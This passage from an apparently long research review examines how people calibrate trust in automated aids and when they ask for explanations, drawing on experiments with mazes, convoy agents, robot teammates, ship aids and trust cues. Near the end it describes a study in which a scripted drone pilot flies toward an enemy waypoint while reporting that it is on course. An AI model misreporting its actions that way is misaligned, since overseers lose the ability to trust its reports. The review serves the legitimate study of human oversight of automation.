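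Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply this framework to explainable AI in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*. They argue that researchers have concentrated on making explanations available and paid too little attention to whether people want them. People also misjudge all three values, so some ask for too many explanations, which breaks up their attention without improving their decisions, while others ask for too few and leave serious risks unexamined.

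Their example of asking too much is a person who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome. She feels that understanding the forecast will let her change the result, although it depends on events outside her control. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. Their examples of asking too little have several causes. Someone using an AI for financial planning may skip the section on its limitations because reading it would make her anxious. Another person may not ask because the system is usually right, or because after some weeks she believes she already knows how it works. Confirmation bias can also lead her to study the reasons for a recommendation she likes and ignore the caveats.

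A small extension of the checking rule shows how feelings and curiosity could produce both failures. Suppose the operator asks whenever

*p* × *d* × *L* + (value to her understanding) + (effect on her feelings) > *c*,

where every term is her own estimate. In clear weather, an explanation that reveals half of all errors is worth 2.5 units to her decision and costs 5. If satisfying her curiosity is worth another 3, she asks anyway. In fog the same explanation is worth 15 to her decision, but if she dreads bad news enough to take 12 off that value, she doesn't ask.

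*Not All Explanations Are Sought* is a position paper with no new data. It takes its list of biases from earlier psychology research and does not measure how much they affect requests for explanations. The formula above could also fit almost any pattern of requests if a researcher chose the values for curiosity and dread afterwards, so it predicts little until someone measures those values independently of the requests.

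Calling a request excessive requires a standard, just as calling an operator complacent does. The forecasting example is clear because the operator has no decision to make. The curious operator is a harder case because what she learns about wind today may help her recognise a bad route next month.

### How people respond to cost

Whatever their motives, people would be expected to use explanations more when doing so takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, helped by an AI whose suggestion was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation always went through a wall, so the explanation contained enough information to expose the error. The experiments varied how much work it took to spot the error.

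Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In the smallest, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the highlighting saved them little effort. The researchers also expected an effect in mazes of 25 by 25 squares but found no clear one.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who saw the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after going through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. When the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong answers, as the checking rule predicts when a mistake costs more.

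These four experiments measured which answers people accepted, and participants saw the explanations whether or not they wanted them. The fifth, with 76 people, came closer to measuring demand because participants had to give up pay to get an explanation. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning less, starting at 50, for solving it with an explanation as well. Over five choices, the pay for the option with the explanation fell when a participant chose it and rose when they declined it. Someone who ended at 70 credits was giving up 30 for the explanation.

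People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents. These are small sums, but they show that people value explanations more when the explanations save them more work.

The results don't show whether people also respond to how informative an explanation is, because the highlighted path and the written directions would expose the same errors to someone who followed them perfectly. But a person tracing written directions may lose her place, which lowers *d* as well as raising *c*, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of *c*. It is also unclear why participants paid, since they may have wanted to finish the maze sooner rather than catch the AI's mistakes. Separating these motives would have required a highlighted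 path that was just as easy to read but hid some of the errors. If participants had paid as much for that path, it would have suggested that they were paying for convenience.

### When an uncertainty display replaces outside checks

An operator can also look for evidence outside the system, and the uncertainty a system displays may affect whether she does. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people decided whether to accept a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which it had answered incorrectly. Before deciding, they could open links in the answer or search the web. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a third a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth shading on individual words.

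People who saw the diagram checked less often. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who were shown no uncertainty information, and they opened links on 32%, compared with 56%. The link figures are doubtful because a breakdown for the diagram group gives 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which cannot average 32%. The single score and the shaded words did not significantly reduce either kind of check.

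Villavicencio and colleagues are concerned that the diagram led people to rely on the model instead of checking its facts independently. But these people may have chosen better moments to check. They searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Searching on a right answer cannot catch an error, so skipping those searches loses little. People who saw no uncertainty searched on 34% of all questions, and did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones.

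This is some of the most direct evidence that a display can help people target their requests, but it is weak because the study found no significant difference between the groups in how much their searches depended on whether the answer was right. The displays also differed in appearance, level of detail, and how the researchers obtained the scores. A clear diagram might reduce searches simply because it looks thorough.

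Better-aimed searches did not lead to better answers either. People who saw the diagram answered 64.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and no display improved accuracy. The searches may have done little to help people tell whether the model was right. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Laypeople reading about an unfamiliar disease may find the right page and still not recognise that it contradicts the model.

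### Explanations on request

Some systems let people choose which explanations to see, so they can ask about whatever they don't understand. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared several ways of doing this in a study of 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on their group, they got no explanations, a dashboard with tabs for different explanations, or one of three chat assistants, the most flexible of which used a language model.

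The dashboard and the assistants drew on the same five explanation methods, which let participants ask:

- which features of the applicant mattered most to the prediction
- how a particular feature affects predictions in general
- what is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- what the AI would predict if the applicant's details were different
- which sequence of steps led to the prediction

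All of these questions concern how the AI arrives at its predictions. The answers provide no new evidence about whether the applicant is creditworthy, so even when the menu includes exactly what a participant wants to ask, the answer is unlikely to reveal an error.

The results are consistent with that. When participants had judged an application correctly at first and the AI then disagreed, they kept their own answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. Sessions averaged 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and, because of the extra conversation, 62 with the language model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

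According to the paper's abstract, the chat assistants led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but the tests found no significant advantage in either. People who used the language model had a worse understanding of which features mattered to the AI's output. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which would also explain why so many abandoned correct answers.

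The chat sessions don't measure how much people wanted explanations, because participants had to view at least two kinds in each conversation and the software alerted them if they tried to continue before then. Someone who would never have asked a question therefore looks the same in the records as someone who was curious about two things.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, describe a similar comparison in which 57 people audited alerts about cyberattacks on drones. This task is closer to supervising a real system, so the study would be useful support, but its reliance results can't count as independent evidence. Apart from the accuracy averages for the two interfaces, the averages, standard deviations and test statistics in the reliance table are identical to those He and colleagues published for the matching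 groups. Two experiments with different people, tasks and sample sizes would not produce the same figures by chance.

A simpler design gives everyone the same explanations and varies only whether people have to request them. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, used this design with 40 people supervising a simulated robot. One group always saw visual explanations of the robot's decisions, and the other saw them only on demand. The groups did not differ significantly in trust in the robot or satisfaction with the explanations.

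With about 20 people in each group, the study would have reliably detected only a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, so the result doesn't show that on-demand explanations are just as good. Trust and satisfaction are also weak evidence of whether the requests were well chosen. Two supervisors could be equally satisfied even if one asked about the robot's riskiest decisions and the other only about routine ones.

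### How to test whether requests follow diagnostic value

The evidence so far suggests that surprise and effort affect when people ask for explanations, but operators may not consider whether an explanation can reveal an error. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the explanations reveal while keeping the system's reliability constant, and count how often people ask for them. If reliability also changed, people might ask more often just because they expected more errors.

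Suppose a route planner is wrong on 20% of routes in every condition and catching an error saves 100 units. One version of its explanations reveals half of the errors and another reveals a tenth. Both have the same length and layout and take equally long to read. Half of the participants pay 5 units for each explanation and the others pay 1. The checking rule then gives these values:

| What the explanation reveals | Value of asking | Cost of 1 | Cost of 5 |
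|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the errors | 10 | Ask | Ask |
| A tenth of the errors | 2 | Ask | Don't ask |

Participants who respond only to price would ask less often when the price is 5, but equally often for both kinds of explanation. Participants who also respond to diagnostic value would ask for the uninformative explanation less often, especially at the higher price. The researchers would compare how often each group asked, because real people would not switch cleanly between always and never asking.

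The experiment should also let participants ask for nothing, which the study of loan applications did not. It should record how long people spend reading explanations, because someone may request one and barely look at it. It could also include routes that participants can see but not change. Requests about those routes can't improve the decision, so they would show how much people ask out of curiosity or for reassurance.

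A brief search found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist. The pricing experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues comes close, since it measured what people would give up for an explanation, but its explanations always exposed the errors. The final experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also comes close, since it measured demand for further information. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a factual claim and chose whether to use it or "do more research". The researchers varied whether the verdict was right, how certain the AI was and whether an explanation addressed its verdict or its uncertainty. However, participants received the explanations without asking, and the experiment compared types of explanation without controlling how many errors each would reveal.

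A direct test would also have to give participants a fair chance to learn how useful the explanations are. In the example, 50 requests would expose about five errors with the informative explanations and one with the others, a difference an attentive person might notice. If the planner were wrong on only 5% of routes, those numbers would fall to about one and probably none. Most explanations of either kind would accompany a good route and show nothing wrong. An operator could use such a planner for weeks without discovering whether its explanations can reveal an error, unless she later found out which routes were bad.

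## What each pattern does to team performance

An operator may know exactly how often the route planner is wrong but misjudge what its explanations can reveal, or the reverse. Combining these two judgements, each of which can be accurate or inaccurate, gives four patterns. They are used here to organise the evidence and are not an established typology.

| | Requests fit what explanations can reveal | Requests do not fit |
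|---|---|---|
| **Trust is calibrated** | She asks when an error is likely and an explanation could reveal it | She knows when errors are likely, but asks for explanations that reveal little or skips ones that reveal a lot |
| **Trust is not calibrated** | She knows what explanations reveal, but asks about too many routes or too few | She misjudges both the planner and its explanations |

### What the patterns cost

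Ten of the planner's 100 routes are bad, and six of those ten are among the 20 foggy flights. Each bad route she accepts carries a penalty of 100 units, and each explanation carries a penalty of 5. The table compares explanations that reveal half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) with those that reveal a tenth (*d* = 0.1).

| Policy | Explanations read | Errors missed, *d* = 0.5 | Total cost | Errors missed, *d* = 0.1 | Total cost |
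|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always ask | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,400 |
| Ask only in fog | 20 | 7 | 800 | 9.4 | 1,040 |

When explanations are informative, an operator who has calibrated trust and makes appropriate requests asks only in fog and loses 800 units. Trusting the planner too much or too little raises the loss to 1,000. She never asks if she thinks the planner is almost never wrong, and she asks about every route if she thinks it is wrong on a fifth of routes in all weather, because she then values each explanation at 10 units.

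When explanations reveal only a tenth of errors, the operator who asks only in fog has a total loss of 1,040, 40 more than if she had never asked. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but the explanations she requests give her almost no information. An operator who knew this would ask only when she thought a route was more likely to be bad than good, so she would not waste requests even if her trust were quite poorly calibrated. The worst result, a loss of 1,400, comes from doubting every route and expecting the explanations to settle the doubt.

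None of the experiments below sorted people into these patterns. Most showed explanations to everyone in a group, whether or not they wanted them, so they measured how the information affected people but not who would have asked for it. Any link between their results and the patterns is therefore an interpretation.

### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 60 people each. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through three half-hour missions while a software agent suggested route changes. Six of its 18 suggestions were wrong. Participants also had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer questions about their surroundings. Messages from a commander said whether each reported danger was real, so an attentive participant could have routed the convoy correctly without the agent.

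One group saw only the agent's suggestions. A second also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. The map showed dangers only on the current route in the first experiment, but on the alternative route too in the second, where the agent's reasons listed all the dangers and explained how it had weighed them.

| What the agent showed | Experiment 1: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Experiment 1: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Experiment 2: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Experiment 2: right suggestions rejected (of 12) |
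|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons accepted just over half of the wrong suggestions, and a short reason cut that share to about a fifth. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Wright and colleagues call this complacency, but the AutoCAMS experiments found that accepting a wrong suggestion does not by itself show that someone neglected the evidence.

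The benefit took little extra time or effort. Average decision times were between 7.5 and 8.1 seconds in all three groups, and neither reported workload nor eye tracking showed a significant difference in effort. People who saw reasons also raised fewer false alarms on the camera task (about 16, versus 21 for those who saw only suggestions). Seeing reasons did not significantly improve their answers to questions about what events meant for the convoy.

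The group that saw reasons alone also gave the agent the lowest trust ratings, averaging 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 without reasons and 61.6 when the age was included. Only the gap between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically significant. The agent was wrong a third of the time, so the group with the lowest trust and the fewest commission errors was plausibly the best calibrated.

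Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain, which is surprising because an old obstacle report would be a sign of one of the route planner's errors. But participants could already tell from the commander's messages whether the danger was real, so they did not need the age and may not have known what to make of it. Wright and colleagues think the ambiguity encouraged them to defer to the agent. The same group scored better on questions about their surroundings, and the researchers suspect this was because they neglected the route decision. An uninformative explanation in the worked example wastes only the time it takes to read, but the extra detail in this experiment seems to have made decisions worse.

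Reasons made almost no difference in the second experiment, where the map already showed most of the information the agent gave. People who saw the age of the report again accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the reason alone, but the difference was not significant, so the evidence that ambiguous details are harmful comes mainly from the first experiment. Decisions took an average of 10.9 seconds without reasons and 12.5 with them, but neither this difference nor the difference in reported workload was significant. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, adds that reasons did not improve situation awareness or performance on the camera task in this experiment.

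In the first experiment, the people who saw suggestions without reasons come closest to plain overtrust. Adding a short reason moved people towards calibrated trust with useful information. By the second experiment, the agent's reasons contained little new information, so asking for them would have been a poor fit however well people judged the agent.

### Machines that share the work

In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people managing several unmanned vehicles with an agent's help got better results when they were given more information. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, cite it among studies whose results largely agree that performance and trust rise, without added workload, when a system shares more of its reasoning. Wright and colleagues add that response times did not increase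 either. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, but since performance also rose, these results fit the pattern of calibrated trust and informative explanations.

Verhagen and colleagues tested a robot that worked alongside people instead of advising them. Seventy-two participants searched a simulated disaster area with the robot and carried victims to safety in a set order. In one version, the robot spoke only when it needed help. In a second it reported what it was doing, and in a third it also said why. A fourth version gave each kind of explanation once and then dropped it, and sent only the most important messages when time was short. Everyone did the task twice, once with the victims divided between human and robot, and once with a shared list that included some victims the robot needed help with.

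The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing the task and asking what the robot was doing, where it was and what it had found:

| Robot's messages | Questions answered correctly, divided task | Questions answered correctly, shared task | Workload (0–100), divided task | Workload (0–100), shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help only | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Actions | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
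| Actions and reasons | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Adapted to the situation | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

All three communicative robots improved situation awareness in the divided task. In the shared task, only the robot that always gave reasons did significantly better than the silent one. Workload did not differ significantly between the four versions. The gains in awareness are partly due to the test's design, since many of the questions were about facts the robot had just reported.

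The researchers reported no significant effect of the robot's messages on team performance, which combined the time left, the share of victims rescued and the share delivered in the right order. Greater situation awareness may still have helped. In the shared task, each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance. If that link was causal, the 15-point gain in awareness from the robot's reasons would have raised performance by about 4 points, which an experiment with 18 people in each group could easily miss.

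People trusted the silent robot less than any robot that communicated, and they left more of the victims they had found to a robot that explained itself than to a silent one. But trust did not predict team performance once the analysis included awareness, workload and the number of messages people sent. The robot also never misidentified a victim, so the experiment can't show whether its messages helped people judge when to trust it. The same messages might have raised trust in a worse robot just as much. An operator may also want to know what a machine is doing so that she doesn't duplicate its work. The cost table leaves out this use of information, but the experiment's results bear on it.

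*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured awareness and performance in separate studies because stopping people to ask questions disrupts their work. In the first study, 48 people watched someone build a house with a robot in Minecraft. They saw no explanation, a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or a decision tree showing the conditions behind its choice. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what it would do next.

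In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot themselves. The tree, which was the better explanation for awareness, gave novices no benefit over no explanation. They finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with either. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed the robot's predictions of their actions as well as its own plans. Some ratings differed significantly, but workload ratings did not.

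Paleja and colleagues think experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it wasn't worth the time. Their situation resembles that of the operator who, when explanations reveal a tenth of errors, asks for them only in fog. The experts may have judged the robot well and still lost time to information they did not need. For a novice with a decision tree, the information was useful but took too much effort to read while building.

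People's ratings of the robot did not reflect these differences in performance. Novices and experts both rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation. The robot also earned more trust among people whose display showed only its plans. A team that chose explanations by its members' preferences would probably have picked the version that helped nobody finish sooner. The split between novices and experts should be treated with some caution, because the researchers made it after seeing two clusters in how fast people built the house alone, and it left only 13 novices and 17 experts.

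### The cost of undertrust

The cost table assumes that the operator accepts every route unless she finds something wrong with it. An operator who undertrusts the planner may also reject good routes. Suppose planning a flight by hand wastes 40 units whenever the planner's route was good. An operator who plans all 20 foggy flights by hand then loses 14 × 40 = 560 units to wasted work and 400 to the four bad routes she accepts in clear weather. Her total loss is 960, compared with 800 for asking in fog. If she plans all 100 flights by hand, she catches every error but loses 3,600 units to wasted work.

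However, a high rejection rate doesn't always indicate undertrust. If planning by hand wasted only 10 units, doing it for every foggy flight would bring the total down to 540, lower than the total for any policy in the table. Whether the operator rejects too much depends on how long manual planning takes and what else she could do with the time.

The same is true of asking. With other work waiting, the loss from each explanation might be 20 units instead of 5, because she neglects that work while she reads. Asking in fog would then lose 400 units to explanations and 700 to missed errors, a total of 1,100, and she would do better never to ask.

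Participants in the second convoy experiment rejected almost a third of the agent's right suggestions, compared with less than a tenth in the first. The map in the second experiment showed more dangers, which helped participants reject wrong suggestions but apparently also gave them more grounds to doubt right ones. Among people who saw no reasons, those with the fuller map accepted 2.25 fewer wrong suggestions and rejected 2.90 more right ones. For them, the fuller map was worth having if rejecting a right suggestion did less than about 78% as much harm as accepting a wrong one. Among people who saw reasons without the age of the report, those with the fuller map accepted only 0.24 fewer wrong suggestions and rejected 2.70 more right ones, so the harm from rejecting a right suggestion would have had to be less than 9% of the harm from accepting a wrong one. These comparisons are rough because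 the two experiments used different people and having two routes to compare made the decision more complicated.

A ship simulation gives clearer evidence that undertrust can worsen performance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students tried to avoid collisions using an aid that recommended turning left or right. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the aid was right on 28 of 32 turns, but students followed only 72% of its correct advice. When they followed it, the ships passed an average of 61 pixels apart on the screen, compared with 32 when they rejected it.

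The students followed 72% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice. Even if they had turned the right way every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have done so on only 0.875 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.32 = 67% of all turns. Accepting all the advice would have given 87.5%, so trying to improve on it made their results worse. The aid may still have been better than nothing, but there was no group without it for comparison.

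Needless caution did not always make the ships less safe. On eight other trials, the advice to stay on course was correct, but students rejected it about a quarter of the time. When they did, the ships passed 69 pixels apart instead of 33, but the students had turned to avoid a collision that was not going to happen. Measuring only safety on those trials would have made undertrust look like an advantage.

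Pharmer and colleagues want people to follow the aid about as often as it is right. This is a tempting standard for calibration, but it doesn't work for someone who can't tell which advice is wrong. If an aid is right with probability *r* and she follows it at random with the same probability, she turns the right way with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)².

If an aid is right 87.5% of the time in a two-choice task and an operator follows it on a random 87.5% of trials, she will be right about 78% of the time. If she always followed it, she would be right 87.5% of the time. Her trust should match the aid's reliability, but she should follow its advice every time unless she has some way to spot its errors or can do better by herself.

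The instructions in this experiment explained that the aid weighed safety, delay and the rules for avoiding collisions. Students followed 72% of its correct turn advice and 68% of its wrong advice. In an earlier study, with a version of the aid that ignored the rules, students followed 66% of the correct advice and 85% of the wrong advice. Explaining the aid once, before the task, may therefore have improved students' judgement without taking any time during the task. But the researchers had also changed the aid itself, and they compared separate studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

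In the second experiment, half of 56 students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The last column of the table covers both halves together:

| Aid's confidence | Turns recommended | Share that were right | Share that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% | 64% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% | 81% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed 76% of correct turn advice, and those who did not followed 75%. Students who saw the figures also followed more of the wrong advice, 61% compared with 51%, but this difference was not significant. Confidence labels also did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues.

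One reason may be that the figures seldom gave students a reason to change their decision. Even at its least confident, the aid was right more often than not, so a student who could not judge the turn herself had no reason to reject its advice. At its most confident, the aid was always right, but she could not have known that from a display of 75% to 80%. She could have understood the figures perfectly and still gained nothing from asking for them, so this is a case of calibrated information with little value for the decision.

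The safety results from this experiment are hard to interpret. According to the published figures, when the aid was wrong, ships passed nearly three times as far apart when students followed its advice as when they rejected it. The advice was wrong partly on safety grounds, so following it should not have increased the distance, and the labels may be reversed.

Undertrust can persist even when automation improves. Pharmer and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but fell further short of how much they should have relied on it. They also report a finding from Patton and Wickens's review that changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected reliance. An operator may therefore notice that a system has improved and say she trusts it more, but still reject its advice almost as often as before.

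### Why the results conflict

The overall evidence on transparency looks more favourable than some of these experiments suggest. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of people working with automation, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Transparency greatly improved the combined accuracy of human and machine, moderately improved their speed, and increased reliance and situation awareness. Two earlier reviews also concluded that transparency generally helps.

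An average like this can be correct and still be a poor guide to a particular display. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works as transparency. In the ship simulation, instructions seemed to help and confidence ratings did not, so two forms of transparency for the same aid can give different results. Comparing several kinds of explanation within one task makes such differences easier to see. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulator, examining how explanation type affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and user preferences.

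Much of the remaining conflict between findings probably comes from differences in what people already knew. Reasons helped convoy supervisors who had a sparse map but not those who had a full one. In Minecraft, a short phrase helped novices, while explanations slowed experts down. Uncertainty can also make explanations more useful. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help. Their performance fell when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the most detailed explanations helped particularly in those cases. The checking rule also predicts this, as long as the explanations can reveal the errors.

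Good performance also means different things across the experiments. People using an advisory system need to catch its errors, while people working with a robot teammate mostly need to coordinate with it. Reading about the robot's plans may help them coordinate without helping them notice mistakes.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The convoy experiments had 20 people in each group, enough to detect medium to large effects but not small ones, so a significant result in one and a non-significant result in another do not necessarily contradict each other. The comparison between novices and experts is even less certain because the groups were smaller and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

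The agent's error rate can change how much reasons help the team, even if people respond to them in the same way. In the first convoy experiment, a short reason lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted by 35 percentage points and raised the share of right ones they rejected by 2 points (not a significant increase). This was a clear improvement because a third of the suggestions were wrong. If the same percentages applied to an agent that was wrong on only 5% of suggestions, people would accept about 1.8 fewer wrong suggestions and reject about 2.0 more right ones out of every 100. The total number of mistakes would hardly change, so showing reasons would help only if accepting a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one.

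## Ways to bring trust and requests into line

The operator of the route planner has to learn that the planner is much less reliable in fog, and which errors its explanations can reveal. Nearly all the interventions researchers have tested address only her trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust in automation. The results were mixed, and none of the studies took place in the field.

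In these papers, researchers usually tested calibration by checking whether people gave a more reliable system higher trust ratings than a less reliable one. This test is also rather weak. Someone who expects a 90% reliable planner to be right 98% of the time, and a 70% reliable one to be right 90% of the time, would pass it while overtrusting both.

### Showing the system's current confidence

An operator who knows only a system's overall reliability has no basis for treating one recommendation differently from another. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated display of the system's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while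 the other half saw its current confidence in its own performance. The display also showed how that confidence had changed over time, according to Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a conference presentation on displays for fighter pilots.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is a little less impressive than it sounds, since they may have taken their estimates partly from the display.

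The experiments that put confidence labels on advice about ships and uncrewed vehicles found no such gain in accuracy. In the ship simulation, the labels gave students little reason to reject any of the advice. The pilots were experts who could see how the aircraft responded and then change their minds, and a drop in the aid's confidence would have been a good reason to do so. Any of these differences could explain the pilots' better result, and an experiment with 15 pilots in each group can't separate their effects.

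Confidence displays have other problems. Wischnewski and colleagues found studies in which uncertainty information increased workload, and one in which unreliable cues led to overtrust. A display can also be no more accurate than the system's assessment of itself. On the Royal Majesty, a confidence figure based on agreement between the receiver and the autopilot would have stayed high until the ship ran aground.

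### Warning operators who rely too much

Operators may also ignore a display that is always there. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose waiting until an operator's choices suggest that she is relying on a system too much, and only then showing her a cue. Their definition of overtrust compares four probabilities:

- *reliability*, the chance that the system does the task correctly
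- *skill*, the chance that the operator would do it correctly by hand
- *trust*, the operator's estimate of the system's reliability
- *self-confidence*, her estimate of her own skill

She overtrusts the system when

*trust* > *self-confidence* and *skill* > *reliability*.

In other words, she thinks the system is better at the task than she is, but it is worse. For undertrust, both inequalities point the other way. The software cannot observe her beliefs, but it can see whether she hands over the task, and it takes this as a sign that she trusts the system more than herself. It has to estimate the second inequality from the conditions, such as the weather. The detection rule then has three steps:

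1. At each task, the software records whether the operator used the automation or worked by hand.
2. If she used the automation when the software estimates that she would have done better herself, it marks the task.
3. If it had also marked at least one of the previous two tasks, it shows her a cue.

One doubtful choice is therefore not enough to trigger a cue. In bad weather, an operator who chooses automatic, then manual, then automatic gets a cue at the third task, but she gets none if she returns to automatic after two manual tasks.

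Okamura and Yamada tested the rule online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone judge the image or judged it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop, and participants had read in the instructions that people get about 75% of the images right. The researchers recruited 194 people but analysed only 116, because the others flew off course and did not finish enough inspections.

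One group received no cue. The others received a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the participant chose the automatic inspection.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
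| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the indicator and the sound of thunder. Every group with cues did significantly more by hand in the storm than before it, but only the group shown the written message worked by hand at a significantly higher rate than the group without a cue. By the last checkpoint in the analysis, 7% of the written-message group were still triggering their cue, compared with 63% of the group shown the cartoon drone. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, which made the next step clearer.

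The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the test averaged over good and bad weather, which would hide an effect that appeared only in the storm. The gain is also about the size one would expect. People judged 86% of the images correctly by hand in the storm, so someone who did 22% of the inspections by hand should have been right about 58% of the time, and someone who did 63% by hand about 73% of the time. The time limit probably did not prevent the others from doing more inspections by hand. Based on the researchers' estimates of how long each step takes, a participant had time to do 14 of the required 22 that way.

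The experiment doesn't show that the timing of the cue mattered. No group received the written message at random moments or at every checkpoint in the storm, so the message might have worked just as well without the detection rule.

The rule also detects something slightly different from overtrust as this report defines it. Suppose a participant correctly believes that the drone is right half the time but thinks she would be right only 40% of the time. She chooses the automatic inspection, and the software classifies her as overtrusting the drone, although her only mistake is about her own skill. The cue might still improve her decision, but a designer who used the rule to measure trust would try to correct the wrong belief.

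A larger problem is that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy. If the operator of the route planner never made a mistake by hand, the rule would flag every route she accepted, even in clear weather, when planning by hand would mostly waste her time. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *skill* by a coefficient that reflects how willing the person is to do the task. A value of 0.8 would solve the problem here, since it is below the planner's reliability in clear weather (0.95) and above its reliability in fog (0.70). But someone has to choose that value, which amounts to deciding how much the operator's time is worth.

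Finally, the software has to estimate when it is worse at the task than the person using it. Okamura and Yamada think designers could calculate a system's reliability from its sensors and algorithms and measure people's skill in trial runs. The cues will be wrong if those estimates are poor, but with good estimates the software could simply hand the task over. The rule is most useful when the estimates are good on average but the operator may have information about the case that the software lacks.

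### Warning operators before they start

Training can change what operators expect before they have seen a system fail. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied 30 teams that photographed ground targets with a simulated drone. In each team, two participants worked as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script.

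Ten teams received "calibration training", which taught them that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. During a practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning. Another ten teams received "coordination training", in which the pilot set an example by sending and requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The rest had ordinary training. All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions, during which the pilot misunderstood messages, applied wrong settings and, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course.

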